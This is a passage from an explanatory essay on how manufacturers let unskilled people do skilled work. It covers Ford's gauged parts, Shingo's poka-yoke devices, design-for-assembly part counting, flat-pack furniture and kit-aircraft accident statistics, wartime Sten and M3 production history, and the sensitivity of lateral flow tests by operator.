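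The chassis line had 45 stations. Assembly's *How to Assemble a Model T* reprints a list of the jobs from Arnold and Faurote's book. One man places the radiator, the next tightens its water connection, and another puts nuts and split pins on its support studs. Each job is easy only if the holes line up and the nuts fit. Ford counted about 5,000 parts in a car, including screws. If one part in a thousand had needed filing, there would have been five misfits in the average car and about 6,000 in a day's production. With a chassis due every 24 seconds, the workers would have had no time to correct them.

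Ford therefore needed interchangeable parts before the line could work. Womack (2013) argues in *Book Value* that the powered line was the last of the changes that followed the Model T's launch in 1908. Before installing it, the company had introduced go/no-go gauges for every part and shared them with its suppliers, standardised the work, and begun delivering materials to the place where workers needed them. If he has the order right, the chassis times for 1913 and 1914 measure the effect of the line and the finer division of work in a factory that already had gauged parts, and leave out what Ford gained by getting rid of the filing.

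Ford also saved much of the labour without a powered line. Twenty-eight men at two benches fitted pistons to their connecting rods, taking about three minutes over each. A foreman with a stopwatch found that they spent four hours of a nine-hour day walking. He split the work into three steps, had the men slide each piece along the bench to the next man, and put an inspector at the end. Fourteen men could then do the work of twenty-eight with the same tools. They made 4,000 assemblies in eight hours, which is about 1 minute 40 seconds of labour for each.

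Even with gauged parts, assembly at first still required skilled workers. In October 1913, "first-class American mechanics" were still assembling Ford's engines, using methods the company's engineers believed were the best possible. The parts no longer needed a fitter, but a man who assembled a whole engine still had to know the order of the steps, how each part went in and how tight to make it. Ford later divided the job into 84 operations, so each worker had to learn only one or a few.

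## Error-proofing

Workers with good fixtures and small, simple jobs still forget parts, pick up the wrong ones or put them in backwards. Error-proofing uses a device or design feature to make a given mistake impossible or reveal it at once. Shigeo Shingo, a Japanese industrial engineer who worked with Toyota, developed the method in the 1960s and called it poka-yoke, from the Japanese for "avoiding inadvertent errors". *Using Poka-Yoke Methods to Improve Employment Potential of Intellectually Disabled Workers* (Treurnicht, Blanckenberg and van Niekerk, 2011) notes that the original name was baka-yoke, or "fool-proofing", which was more insulting to the workers.

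Shingo distinguished errors from defects. An error is something a worker does wrong or forgets to do, and a defect is the resulting fault in the product. In *A Brief Tutorial on Mistake-proofing, Poka-Yoke, and ZQC*, Grout and Downs quote his argument that an error need not become a defect if somebody notices and corrects it in time. They define a poka-yoke device as one that either prevents a mistake or makes it obvious at a glance.

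### The missing spring

Shingo's first example was a small switch with two push buttons and a spring under each. Workers sometimes left out a spring, and the manufacturer had to send technicians to customers to repair the switches. Shingo had each worker count two springs into a small dish before starting. If a spring was still in the dish at the end, the worker knew that the switch lacked one and could put it in. After the change, according to Lean Blog's *Poka-Yoke and Shigeo Shingo* (2024), no switches were missing springs.

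In *Using Poka-Yoke Techniques for Early Defect Detection*, the manufacturing consultant Michel Baudin (2014) doubts that the dish counts as a poka-yoke, because it adds a step that he expects a new or hurried worker to skip. He would prefer something like a feeler above the line that responds only to a switch of the right height, since the springs presumably hold the buttons up. The dish reveals a missing spring only if the worker remembers to fill it and then look at it.

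### Detecting the error

Shingo's devices detect errors in three ways. A contact device checks a physical property of the work, such as its shape or whether a part is present. Grout and Downs quote an example from General Motors, where a machine welded nuts to the underside of a metal panel. The nuts fed in automatically, out of the operator's sight. If the feed jammed, the machine ran without a nut, and sometimes nobody noticed until a worker tried to bolt a part to the finished car body. Engineers ran an insulated wire through the electrode so that the wire touched the nut. When there was no nut to complete the circuit, the machine stayed idle.

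A fixed-value device checks a count, as the dish does with two springs. *Universal design of workplaces through the use of Poka-Yokes* (Miralles, Holt and colleagues, 2011) describes a Spanish workshop where workers packing screws often lost count. The workshop gave them a board with one cell for each screw. When the board was full, they tipped the screws into the bag.

A motion-step device checks that the worker has done the steps in the right order. A reader of Baudin's blog, who had discussed the method with Shingo in 1989, gave the example of an automatic car that starts only when the selector is in park. Software can enforce much longer sequences.

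A device that detects an error can stop the work or only give a warning. Workers interviewed in three assembly workplaces for *Cognitive Ergonomics of Assembly Work from a Job Demands–Resources Perspective* described both. Lamps showed them whether they had tightened a screw, and a "quality alarm" stopped the moving line when someone had done a task wrongly or not at all.

A warning works only if the worker notices it, understands it and acts on it. *Mistake-Proofing the Design of Health Care Processes* (Grout, 2007), a book for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, therefore ranks warnings below devices that stop the process, and puts devices that force the correct result at the top. Its examples include three devices that protect against scalding bathwater. A plastic ring changes colour at 40 °C, but the hot water keeps running. A valve on the tap shuts off the flow at 47 °C.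 A mixing valve adds cold water automatically.

Shingo also wanted the check to come as early as possible. The wire in the welding machine detects a missing nut before the weld, so there is no defect to repair. The dish reveals a missing spring after assembly, when the same worker can still correct the mistake cheaply. If neither kind of check is possible, the next worker on the line can do the check.

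### How many defects escape

A simple formula gives the number of defects that get past a device:

defects that escape = operations × error rate × (1 − share blocked)

Suppose workers carry out a million operations and make an error in 0.3 percent of them, producing 3,000 defects. An error-proofing device that blocks 99 percent of the errors would reduce the number of defects to 30.

Even a low error rate adds up when a product takes many operations. With a hundred operations and an error rate of 0.3 percent at each, about 26 percent of products would contain at least one error. A device that blocked 99 percent of the errors at every step would reduce that share to about 0.3 percent.

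If novices made errors 3 percent of the time, ten times as often as experienced workers, they would produce 30,000 defects without the device and 300 with it. That is a tenth of what experienced workers produce without the device. A device that blocked only 90 percent of errors would be enough for novices to match experienced workers who don't have one.

The novices would still be slower. The device would catch 29,700 of their errors, compared with 2,970 for the experienced workers. If each correction took a minute, the novices would spend 495 hours on corrections and the experienced workers about 50.

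### What studies have measured

There is little evidence on novices. The most useful study would give untrained and experienced people the same job, with and without the device, and count the defects. The dental-implant experiment had this design, but it tested a drill guide and measured accuracy rather than defects. The closest factory studies involve people with disabilities, who are not typical novices, though many of them could not do the job before the redesign.

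Treurnicht and colleagues redesigned the assembly of ribbon cables, the flat cables inside computers, for three inexperienced workers with mild or borderline intellectual disability, whose usual activities included recycling, ironing and needlework. An adjustable base set the length of each cable, and a test circuit revealed short circuits. Over three days, two of the three became about as productive as one experienced worker. The third understood the process but could not handle the small parts. The study measured speed rather than defects in the cables, and three people are too few to show how often such a redesign would succeed.

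Grout describes a before-and-after study by Erlandson, Noblett and Phelps (1998) at an American training centre for students with cognitive impairments. The students assembled clamps for car fuel filters, and at first only 35 to 70 percent of the clamps were acceptable. With a new fixture that made mistakes difficult, nearly 100 percent were acceptable and output per hour rose. The centre then produced 100,000 clamps, and none were returned. Practice may account for some of the improvement, but the study is good evidence that people who make errors in about half their work can produce acceptable parts after a redesign.

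The study by Miralles and colleagues is also a before-and-after case. It covered twelve disabled workers and five workstations, or 60 possible pairings of worker and station. At first, 37 pairings were unworkable. The changes made 21 of them workable, which leaves 16, although the paper gives 15. No worker could assemble lamps at an acceptable rate before the changes, and only four could afterwards. These figures measure who could do each job, not how many defects workers made. Some of the changes were also closer to fixtures than to error-proofing. For example, workers at one station had trouble aiming a powered screwdriver, so the workshop fixed it in place and had them bring the work to it.

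Manufacturers have reported much larger numbers, all from before-and-after comparisons. The first three rows below come from AHRQ's web edition of Grout's book, and the last comes from Grout's account of a system that lights up the bin holding the next part the worker needs.

| Defects per million | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRW, defective parts | 288 | 2 | 99.3% |
| DE-STA-CO, omitted parts | 800 | 10 | 98.8% |
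| DE-STA-CO, all types of defect | 40,000 | 200 | 99.5% |
| Lighted bins, omitted parts | 400 | 2 | 99.5% |

These reductions make it plausible that the devices block 99 percent of errors, at least in successful cases. But the reduction equals the share of errors blocked only if the workers' own error rate stayed the same, and companies that install such devices often change other things too. Companies are also more likely to publish successes than failures.

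Shingo claimed to have eliminated defects. Six Sigma Daily, a trade publication, repeats his report that in 1977 a Matsushita washing-machine line making 30,000 units a month went a month without a defect. Even if the count was right, 30,000 units without a defect is statistically consistent with a true defect rate as high as about one in 10,000.

Hospitals long used one standard fitting, the Luer connector, for tubes leading to veins, the stomach and the area around the spinal cord, so a nurse could attach a syringe meant for a vein to a tube in a patient's back. *Local anesthetic overdose during nurse-led epidural analgesia due to occlusion alarm misinterpretation* cites a review that found 130 reported misconnections involving spinal and nerve tubes between 1999 and 2019. In 38 of them, a drug intended for a vein went into the epidural space, just outside the membrane around the spinal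 cord. The newer NRFit connector for spinal and nerve tubes does not fit a Luer connector.

The review's figures can't show whether incompatible connectors prevent misconnections. The review counted cases but not how many connections staff had made, so it gives no error rate to compare with a later one. New fittings can also cause new problems. *Accidental epidural catheter removal rates and strength required for disconnection* notes that clinicians reported blockages and disconnections after an earlier version of the standard came out in 2010.

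### Limits

A device prevents only the errors that its designer foresaw. An NRFit connector stops a nurse from attaching the wrong tube, but not from injecting the wrong drug. *Refractory Status Epilepticus Following Erroneous Intrathecal Injection of Tranexamic Acid* describes prolonged seizures after a drug that reduces bleeding was injected into the spine by mistake, and warns that the connector may not prevent someone from picking up the wrong vial.

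This is likely to matter more for novices. Grout uses the psychologist Donald Norman's distinction between a slip, in which someone means to do the right thing but does something else, and a mistake, in which the intention itself is wrong. Error-proofing works better on slips, because the designer has to know the correct action in advance. An experienced worker who leaves out a spring has made a slip. A novice may not know what to do, and can make errors that no experienced person would think of. Suppose the device in the earlier example covers only 80 percent of the novices' errors and blocks 99 percent of those. Then 6,240 of their 30,000 errors escape, about twice as many as experienced workers make with no device.

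Devices also break. Grout describes how two heart patients died in one procedure room of an American hospital in January 2002, after staff plugged an oxygen regulator into a nitrous oxide outlet. Pins in different positions should have made this impossible, but one pin had broken off. In a worked example, Grout gives an error a 5 percent chance of occurring and the device a 1 percent chance of failing, so both happen together 0.05 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that each failure is independent, but a broken pin stays broken until someone notices, which may be why two patients died instead of one. Grout suggests a design in which the pins open the gas flow, so that a regulator with a missing pin delivers nothing.

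Workers can bypass a device that gets in their way. Grout informally asked manufacturing workers who owned table saws about the blade guard, and most said they had removed it, usually because it got in the way. Bruce Hamilton, president of the training organisation GBMP, writes that a device will not last if it causes the worker strain. The lighted bins also made the work faster, so workers had little reason to avoid them.

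Even a device that works perfectly can leave a novice stuck. Metal Molder, a toy sold in 1997, let children cast small charms from molten metal. It had so many safety locks that when it stopped, the children could not tell which condition they had failed to meet. An experienced worker can often figure out why a machine has stopped, but a novice may need a signal that identifies the error, or someone to ask.

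Finally, somebody has to understand the process well enough to design the device. The hardware is often cheap. AHRQ reports that half of 112 examples in Shingo's book cost about $100 or less in 1986 dollars, and 90 percent cost no more than $1,000. At the Dana Corporation, a production worker built a device in his garage for $6, and it eliminated a defect that had been costing $500,000 a year. But he already knew the job and the defect. Treurnicht and colleagues had to list six kinds of error before they designed their cable station, including a socket put on the wrong way round and a ragged cut that could cause a short circuit.

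The device can also move the difficulty to another worker. Grout gives the example of a jet engine hub with a slightly different size of set screw for each fan blade, so that only the correct blade fits in each position. Mechanics can no longer mix up the blades, but the machine shop has to make every screw hole the right size.

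## Products designed for unskilled makers

A designer can also change the product itself, which jigs and gauges mostly leave as it was, so that the assembler has fewer chances to make a mistake. Such a product has few parts, each shaped so that it guides itself into position. Its fasteners are all the same, and it needs no adjustment after assembly. The assembler may be a new factory worker or a customer at home who will do the job only once.

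### Counting the parts

Geoffrey Boothroyd and Peter Dewhurst, engineers who worked together in the United States, turned this into a method called design for assembly. In *DFMA*, Dewhurst and Meeker trace the method to the 1970s, when manufacturers discovered that a robot needed extra equipment to feed and grip parts before it could place them. Robots of that period could not untangle two springs or wiggle a screw until it caught the thread. A product simple enough for such a robot to assemble is probably simple enough for a novice, who has the advantage of eyes and fingers.

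The method first asks whether each part needs to exist. A part counts as essential if it has to move relative to the parts already in place, if it has to be of a different material, or if the other parts could not go in or come out unless it were separate. The designer tries to eliminate every other part or merge it with a neighbour. The next step is to estimate from tables how long a worker will need to handle and insert each part. The method then compares the total with an ideal of about three seconds per essential part:

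assembly efficiency = (3 seconds × essential parts) ÷ estimated assembly time

Suppose a plastic box has a lid held down by four screws, each with a washer. The box and lid are essential, because nothing could go into the box if they were one piece. The screws and washers only hold the lid on, so a designer might replace them with clips molded into the lid. With invented but plausible times, the comparison looks like this:

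| | Screwed lid | Snap-on lid |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | 10 | 2 |
| Position the box | 3 s | 3 s |
| Fit the lid | 5 s | 5 s |
| Place four washers | 12 s | none |
| Drive four screws | 32 s | none |
| Total | 52 s | 8 s |
| Efficiency | 6 ÷ 52 = 12% | 6 ÷ 8 = 75% |

Besides saving time, the clips prevent mistakes that can happen with the screwed lid, where a novice might forget a washer, start a screw crooked or tighten it until the plastic cracks. But the clips work only if the mold forms them accurately, so the care once needed to assemble each lid is now needed to make the mold.

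*Design for Assembly*, an engineering paper, gives an example with 24 parts, including three pieces of sheet metal and a spindle. If the spindle can snap into place and a single, more complicated piece can replace the three sheet metal ones, only two parts remain. The other 20 parts apparently only held those four together. If the spindle can't snap in, a design with four parts may still be possible.

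Reducing the number of parts also reduces the need for adjustment. If five parts in a row can each be 0.1 mm too long, the row can be 0.5 mm too long, and somebody may have to file or shim it. A single part that replaces them has only its own error. Course notes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology mention this benefit and also advise designers to use standard parts across a range of products and to allow the widest tolerances they can. Standard parts prevent mistakes because a worker who has only one kind of screw can't pick the wrong one.

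Whitney (2004), in lecture slides for a course at MIT, distinguished between making each assembly step easier and cutting the number of parts. Cutting parts changes the architecture of the whole product, and he noted that advanced plastics had made it more attractive. It is harder to do late in the design process, because by then other engineers have designed around the parts. The University of Arkansas's *Design for Assembly Principles* says that no real product consists only of parts that pass the tests.

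The estimates depend on judgment. People using the tables must decide, for instance, whether a part is easy to grasp or presents handling difficulties, and they decide differently. When Summers and Mocko (2012) had a class of mechanical engineering students analyse the same clicker pen, the estimates of its assembly time ranged from 23.64 to 44.89 seconds. That range is too wide for choosing between two similar designs, though it would hardly matter when one design has 24 parts and the other has two. The method also measures handling time, which is a poor guide to whether a newcomer will know what to do next.

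### Flat-pack furniture

A person who builds a cabinet from planks has to measure, saw the boards square, cut the joints and finish the surfaces. A flat-pack furniture factory does this work in advance, cutting the panels to size, covering the edges and drilling the holes, usually in positions that line up one panel with the next. The buyer has to work out which piece goes where and fasten the pieces together with a screwdriver or a hex key.

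Manufacturers have kept trying to remove the skill that assembly still requires. The Sunday Post's *Race to the furnish* describes IKEA's wedge dowel, a ridged fitting that slots into an opening and needs no screws, bolts or tools. IKEA's range and supply manager claimed that a buyer could assemble a table with these joints in less than three minutes. That is the company's own claim, and a table has few parts to mix up, but buyers no longer have to choose a fastener or judge how hard to tighten it.

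Even so, many buyers struggle. *The effects of grouping parts of ready-to-assemble products on assembly time*, a 1995 experimental study, attributes this to unclear instructions and badly grouped parts, and reports that people often spend much of the assembly time looking for the right piece. The factory could reduce that search by packing the parts in a better order, without changing the furniture. Miles Richardson, a doctoral student at Derby University, identified seven characteristics that all self-assembly products share, timed people as they built furniture kits and counted their errors. According to Times Higher Education, he combined the effects of these characteristics into a formula that rates how difficult a kit will be. A manufacturer could use the formula to find a bad design before selling it.

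The best evidence on lay assemblers comes from a Norwegian experiment by Wiking, Brattfjell and colleagues (2015). They gave 80 students, half of them women, an IKEA kitchen trolley to build alone in at most 30 minutes. Half the students had IKEA's step-by-step instructions and the rest had only a picture of the finished trolley. Jarrett (2015), in *Are women really better than men at furniture assembly (as IKEA claim)?*, reports the averages, with quality on a scale where 10 is a perfectly built trolley:

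| | Time with instructions | Time without | Quality with instructions | Quality without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 22.5 min | 24.8 min | 8.9 | 7.6 |
| Women | 23.7 min | 28.4 min | 7.5 | 5.7 |

Averaged over both sexes, the instructions saved about three and a half minutes and raised the quality score from 6.7 to 8.2. The true saving may have been larger, because the half-hour limit cut off anyone who needed longer. Women without instructions averaged 28.4 minutes, which suggests that many of them reached the limit.

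The students who had only the picture, with no plan or order of steps, still got most of the way to building a trolley within half an hour. They could hardly have done that with a stack of timber, however good the instructions. The experiment didn't test this, so we can't measure how much the factory's work contributed, but it must be much more than the difference between 6.7 and 8.2.

Assembling the kit still took some skill. Wiking and colleagues also tested how well each student could mentally rotate shapes. Students who did badly on the test spent longer with the instructions, and when the researchers controlled for this ability, the difference between the quality of men's and women's assembly disappeared. If a panel fits two ways round, the buyer has to work out which way is correct, whereas an off-centre hole would let it fit only one way.

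### Kit aircraft

Amateurs also build aeroplanes, and some carry passengers in them. Many buy a kit. In the more advanced metal kits, the manufacturer uses computer-controlled machines to punch matching holes in the skins and the frame beneath them. The builder lines up the holes and rivets through them. If the factory punched the holes correctly, lining them up also makes the structure straight. Builders of earlier kits often had to construct a large jig to hold the frame straight while they drilled it.

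Building a two-seat metal aeroplane from a kit still commonly takes well over a thousand hours. *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012), a study by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, cites a claim by the kit maker Van's Aircraft that its "quick-build" kits shorten this by 35 to 40 percent. That would reduce a 1,500-hour build to between 900 and 975 hours.

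American law limits how much more of the work a manufacturer can take over. To register an aircraft as amateur-built, the builder must have done more than half of the fabrication and assembly tasks, for education or recreation. If the factory has done 40 percent of the tasks, the builder may pay someone else to do less than 10 percent. Because the rule is based on the number of tasks, regardless of their length or difficulty, a manufacturer can do much of the difficult work and still leave the amateur with more than half of the tasks. Van's, for example, sells standard and quick-build versions of the same aeroplane, and both satisfy the rule. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks kits for the amateur's share of the work but does not evaluate whether they will make a safe aircraft.

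The first aircraft kits with factory-made components appeared in the 1970s. In the summer of 2011, the Experimental Aircraft Association, the builders' main organisation, surveyed owners and shared the answers with the NTSB. Of those who had built or were building an aircraft, 77 percent had used a kit, 20 percent had worked from plans and raw materials, and 3 percent had designed their own.

Kit builders still relied on people with more experience. They most often named other amateur builders as a source of help, then the kit manufacturer, the association's volunteer technical counselors and aircraft mechanics. The association also ran a workshop in which beginners made a small section of wing, meant to include most of the skills needed to build a whole Van's aeroplane. Builders of this kind of kit still have to learn to rivet, but they need fewer different skills, which they repeat for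 months.

#### What the accidents show

Homebuilt aircraft crash more often than others. General aviation covers most private flying, and in 2011 homebuilts were nearly 10 percent of American general aviation aircraft but had about 15 percent of the accidents and 21 percent of the fatal accidents. From 2001 to 2010, they had 2.5 to 3 times as many accidents per hour flown as comparable aircraft, and about four times as many fatal accidents.

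It would be easy to blame the builders, but a homebuilt aircraft can crash because its maker assembled it badly, because its pilot flew it badly, or because nobody yet knows how this particular aircraft behaves. The NTSB compared what went wrong in each group over the decade:

| Share of accidents, 2001–2010 | Homebuilt, all | Others, all | Homebuilt, fatal | Others, fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
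| Engine or propulsion failure | 23.2% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.5% |
| Failure of another system or component | 9.4% | 4.8% | 8.9% | 3.6% |
| Loss of control in flight | 23.1% | 13.7% | 43.9% | 29.7% |

These are shares of all accidents, and homebuilts had a higher accident rate overall. Multiplying the shares by the difference in overall rates gives a rough estimate of the risk per hour. Per hour, homebuilts had about four to five times as many accidents from engine failure as other aircraft, five to six times as many from the failure of other components, and four to five times as many from loss of control in flight. For all other causes combined, the ratio was between about 1.6 and 2. Mechanical failure and loss of control both contributed heavily to the excess, so neither how the aircraft were built nor how they were flown can explain all of it.

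The NTSB found few structural failures. It reported that the faults were mostly in other systems and were typically peculiar to one aircraft. In one case, a badly installed coolant fitting let a converted car engine overheat. In another, a hose clamp in the wrong position rubbed through an oil line. The kit maker decides where the rivets go, but the builder often chooses the engine and has to work out the plumbing around it. This may be why most of the faults were outside the structure, though the NTSB did not compare aircraft by how much of each system came ready-made.

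Amateurs did not cause all of the engine failures. One engine lost power because of loose or cross-threaded spark plugs after a certified mechanic had overhauled it. In many other cases, investigators could establish only that the engine had stopped or lost power. Converted car engines accounted for 23 percent of the engine failures in 2011 but powered only 15 percent of the homebuilt aircraft in accidents, which suggests that the choice of engine mattered as well as how carefully the builder installed it.

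Kits do not appear to have made homebuilt flying safer overall. Among the 102 aircraft that crashed in 2011 while still owned by their builders, 80 percent came from kits and 19 percent from plans. In the survey, the shares among people who had finished an aircraft were 79 and 19 percent. Among aircraft bought second-hand, kits made up 67 percent of those in accidents and 66 percent of those in the survey. If kits removed an important cause of accidents, they should have made up a smaller share of the crashes than of the survey. Kits may have let less skilled people build aircraft as sound as those that more skilled people build from plans, or most accidents may have had causes that a kit doesn't affect. The survey was voluntary and the figures don't account for how much each aircraft flew, so the match is only suggestive.

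New homebuilts are particularly risky. Among aircraft that had accidents between 2001 and 2010 and whose flying hours the NTSB knew, 9 percent of homebuilts had flown for less than ten hours, compared with 0.3 percent of other aircraft. The FAA requires a period of test flying, usually 40 hours, away from populated areas and normally without passengers. In 2011, 34 homebuilts had accidents during test flying, 11 from engine failure and 10 from loss of control in flight. The NTSB concluded that more tests before the first flight could prevent some engine failures. It pointed to Canada, where a builder must report a test showing that enough fuel reaches the engine in every flight attitude.

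The first flight of a homebuilt aircraft tests both the builder's work and the pilot's ability, because most builders make the flight themselves. Accidents in second-hand aircraft help separate the two. In 2011, ten accidents happened on the first flight of a new homebuilt, and 14 happened on the first flight after someone bought a used one. The used aircraft had already flown, so the pilot's unfamiliarity with the aircraft is a more likely explanation than an undiscovered building fault. We can't tell which kind of first flight is more dangerous, because we don't know how many of each ended without an accident.

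The pilots were generally experienced. Over the decade, the median homebuilt pilot in an accident had flown 1,000 hours, compared with 810 for pilots of comparable aircraft, but had only 61 hours in that type of aircraft, compared with 152. AviationPros' *NTSB Spotlights Safety Factors for Homebuilt Aircraft* quotes the NTSB's chairman, Deborah Hersman, on seasoned pilots who have accidents "so early in the life of structurally sound airplanes". One builder, a 64-year-old student pilot, had never flown an aeroplane with a tailwheel until he took off in the one he had made. The tail rose sooner than he expected, and he climbed too steeply, stalled and lost control.

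### Submachine guns in the Second World War

Governments have simplified products for unskilled makers when they needed large numbers quickly. In 1940 Britain was short of small arms and was buying the Thompson submachine gun from the United States at about $200 each. The Sten, which British designers produced in 1941, cost about £2 10s ($10) and is usually said to have taken about five hours of labour to make. British and Canadian factories made around four million. The makers included Lines Brothers, a toy company that already had experience pressing sheet metal in large quantities.

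The American equivalent was the M3, which the Army adopted at the end of 1942. A General Motors division that made car headlamps in peacetime built it for about $20. The older Thompson had cost $200, but the Army simplified it and ordered it in huge numbers, which brought the price down to about $45 by 1944. The M3 therefore saved a little more than half, though the saving looks larger if it is compared with the $200 Thompson.

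Some of the saving left soldiers with less reliable guns. The Sten had a reputation for jamming and for firing when dropped, and early M3s had enough problems that the Army introduced a revised version in late 1944. Both governments accepted this because many soldiers would otherwise have had to wait for a better gun. A product can be simplified further if its buyer tolerates a higher failure rate, which is one reason wartime examples are a poor guide to what civilian manufacturers can do.

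The low labour figures also leave out the skilled work of making the dies. Toolmakers were among the most skilled people in the factory, and their work could take months. That would have been far too expensive for a few hundred guns, but it added almost nothing to the cost of each gun when the factory made hundreds of thousands.

Resistance groups in occupied Europe made submachine guns without the tooling that British factories had. In Warsaw, two Polish engineers designed the Błyskawica, which borrowed from the Sten, and underground workshops made about 700. Groups in Denmark and Norway copied the Sten itself. The Sten was designed for semi-skilled workers equipped with large sets of dies. The resistance groups could not order these, so trained engineers and machinists had to do the work that the dies did in a British factory, and output stayed in the hundreds or low thousands.

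## Kits and standard reagents in laboratory biology

A laboratory kit moves skilled work from the user to a supplier, as a kit aircraft does when the factory punches the holes. An aircraft builder can see whether two holes line up, but the user of a biology kit usually can't see whether a reagent (a substance that takes part in the test reaction) has degraded. The supplier therefore also has to provide a way to check.

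### What a kit takes over

A laboratory can test a patient's sample for a protein from a particular virus by using antibodies, molecules that bind to that protein and to little else. A technician dilutes the antibodies to the right strength, measures out the sample, waits the right time at each stage, washes away whatever has not bound, and compares the resulting colour with that of samples whose content is known.

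A lateral flow test, the plastic cassette that millions of people used during the COVID-19 pandemic, does most of this on a strip. *COVID-19* (Peto, 2021), a British evaluation of these tests, describes how they work. The user puts the sample on a pad, where antibodies attach to the protein. The liquid then carries them along the strip, past two lines of other antibodies. The test line appears only if the protein is present, while the control line should always appear.

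| Job | Laboratory test | Lateral flow test |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing and checking reagents | The technician | The manufacturer, before sale |
| Measuring | The technician, with a pipette | The user counts drops |
| Timing | The technician times each stage | The strip sets the pace, and the user times only the reading |
| Interpreting | The technician compares with known samples | The user looks for a line |
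| Noticing a failed test | The technician runs known samples alongside | The control line is missing |

A supplier can take over these jobs gradually, as the makers of home pregnancy tests did. The first kit sold in the United States, in the late 1970s, came with ready-made reagents, but the user still had to mix them with urine in a test tube, leave the tube undisturbed for two hours and look for a dark ring in a mirror underneath. Lateral flow tests, sold from 1988, gave a result in minutes and left the user little to do except wet the strip and read it.

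The control line is a limited form of error-proofing. It shows that liquid flowed along the strip, but a user who hardly touched the inside of the nose with the swab will still see the line. *Multidisciplinary assessment of the Abbott BinaxNOW SARS-CoV-2 point-of-care antigen test* notes that the test has no control for sample quality.

### Tests that almost anyone may run

American law has a category of "waived" tests, which need very little skill. Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), a laboratory needs a certificate before it tests material from the human body. According to G2 Intelligence's *CLIA Corner*, a laboratory that runs only waived tests still needs one but is exempt from the quality standards and routine inspections that other laboratories face. NIH's *CLIA Waived Tests* (2024) lists school clinics and local pharmacies among the places that may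 offer these tests.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which tests qualify, and a test it has cleared for home use qualifies automatically. The statute requires a test to be simple and to have "an insignificant risk of an erroneous result". According to FDA's *Recommendations for Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Waiver Applications* (2020), a simple test should let the user put in an unprocessed sample, such as blood from a fingertip, do nothing during the analysis, and read the result without calculation or interpretation. A test that needs plasma or serum does not count as simple, because somebody has to separate it from the blood first.

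Much of this guidance is about error-proofing. FDA prefers features that prevent an error, such as a channel that stops the user from placing a strip wrongly, or a lock that withholds the result if the reagents have expired. Where that isn't practical, the device should warn the user. FDA advises manufacturers not to rely on training alone.

It also asks them to find out how far a user can stray from the instructions before the result goes wrong. In one example, the instructions call for three drops. The manufacturer tests every number from one to six and finds errors with fewer than two or more than five. Two to five drops is therefore acceptable, like a dimension within its tolerance, and the manufacturer has to show that the device will alert a user who goes outside that range.

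Most manufacturers also have to compare trained operators with people who have little or no experience of laboratory testing. The waiver covers the test only as the manufacturer designed it. If a laboratory changes the procedure in any way, the test becomes high-complexity, according to LabCE's *Complexity of POCT*.

Automation can close the gap between trained and untrained operators. *Prospective, multi-site evaluation of the Cepheid Xpert Xpress CoV-2 plus test* examined a machine that detects the genetic material of the COVID-19 virus, which usually requires a specialised laboratory. Untrained users' results agreed with the reference test on 98.6 percent of positive samples and trained users' on 97.8 percent, a difference well within chance. On negative samples the untrained users did slightly better. The two groups tested different samples on different versions of the instrument, so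 this doesn't mean that training does harm, but there is no sign that the untrained users needed it.

### One device, three kinds of operator

Lateral flow tests leave more for the user to do. In the second half of 2020, the British government examined 64 of them, and only 19 met its criteria in the laboratory. It may take experts to judge the quality of a kit that anyone can use.

The evaluators tested a device from the company Innova more than any other. Three kinds of operator used it on people who had tested positive by PCR, the standard laboratory method. Sensitivity is the share of those infections that the device detected.

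| Operator | Infections detected | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory scientists | 156 of 198 | 78.8% | 72.4–84.3% |
| Trained health workers | 156 of 223 | 70.0% | 63.5–75.9% |
| Self-trained members of the public | 214 of 372 | 57.5% | 52.3–62.6% |

The laboratory staff had performed several hundred of these tests, while the members of the public had read a protocol just before swabbing themselves. Although the test needs no specialist training, the public missed 42.5 percent of infections, twice the 21.2 percent that laboratory staff missed.

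But Peto did not assign people to operators at random. The scientists tested swabs from volunteers at a government laboratory, and the public tested themselves at regional centres in a different phase of the evaluation. The device detects infections more easily when viral loads are high, so its sensitivity would be lower in a group with lower viral loads, no matter who did the testing.

Viral load explains only a little of the gap between the scientists and the health workers, based on a rough check of Peto's figures. In samples with more than 100,000 copies of viral RNA per millilitre, the scientists detected 95 percent of infections (116 of 122) and the health workers 94 percent (124 of 132). Below that level, the scientists detected 53 percent (40 of 76) and the health workers 35 percent (32 of 91). If both had tested the same mix of viral loads, the gap would have been about 7 percentage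 points instead of 9. Skill seems to matter mainly when there isn't much virus, perhaps because the line is faint or because a slightly poor swab can then pick up too little virus to detect. The breakdown does not include the public, so we can't tell how much of their larger gap came from lack of skill.

The device also failed to give a valid result in 5.6 percent of tests, most often because liquid did not pass properly onto the strip. The failure rate was 16.8 percent at one school and 0.7 percent across three others. A bad batch or local differences in handling could have caused the higher rate.

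Deeks, Dinnes and colleagues (2021), in *Letter to the Editor regarding Peto T*, objected that the paper had left out a result from the armed forces, where the device detected only 13 of 46 infections (28 percent). Lee and Peto (2021), in *Letter to the editor in response to a letter by Deeks*, replied that they had designed that study to test feasibility, and that there was too little infection at the time to measure accuracy properly. The small number of infections can't explain all of the shortfall, since the confidence interval for the armed forces result reaches only 43 percent.

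A later and much larger study, *Test performance of lateral flow rapid antigen tests for COVID-19* (Hogg, Boots and colleagues, 2023), estimated a similarly low sensitivity of about 26 percent among Welsh care home staff who tested themselves routinely while they had no symptoms. Some of them may have had only the remains of an old infection, which PCR can detect for weeks. A difference in who takes the test can thus lower the sensitivity by more than the gap between Peto's scientists and the public.

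Other comparisons of operators disagree. In the BinaxNOW study, sensitivity was 57 percent when patients or their caregivers did the test and 74 percent when trained health workers did, even though the patients had in-person guidance. The difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.10). *A prospective diagnostic evaluation of accuracy of self-taken and healthcare worker-taken swabs* reported higher sensitivity for swabs that people took themselves, using only written and pictorial instructions (90.5 percent), than for swabs that health workers took (78.3 percent).

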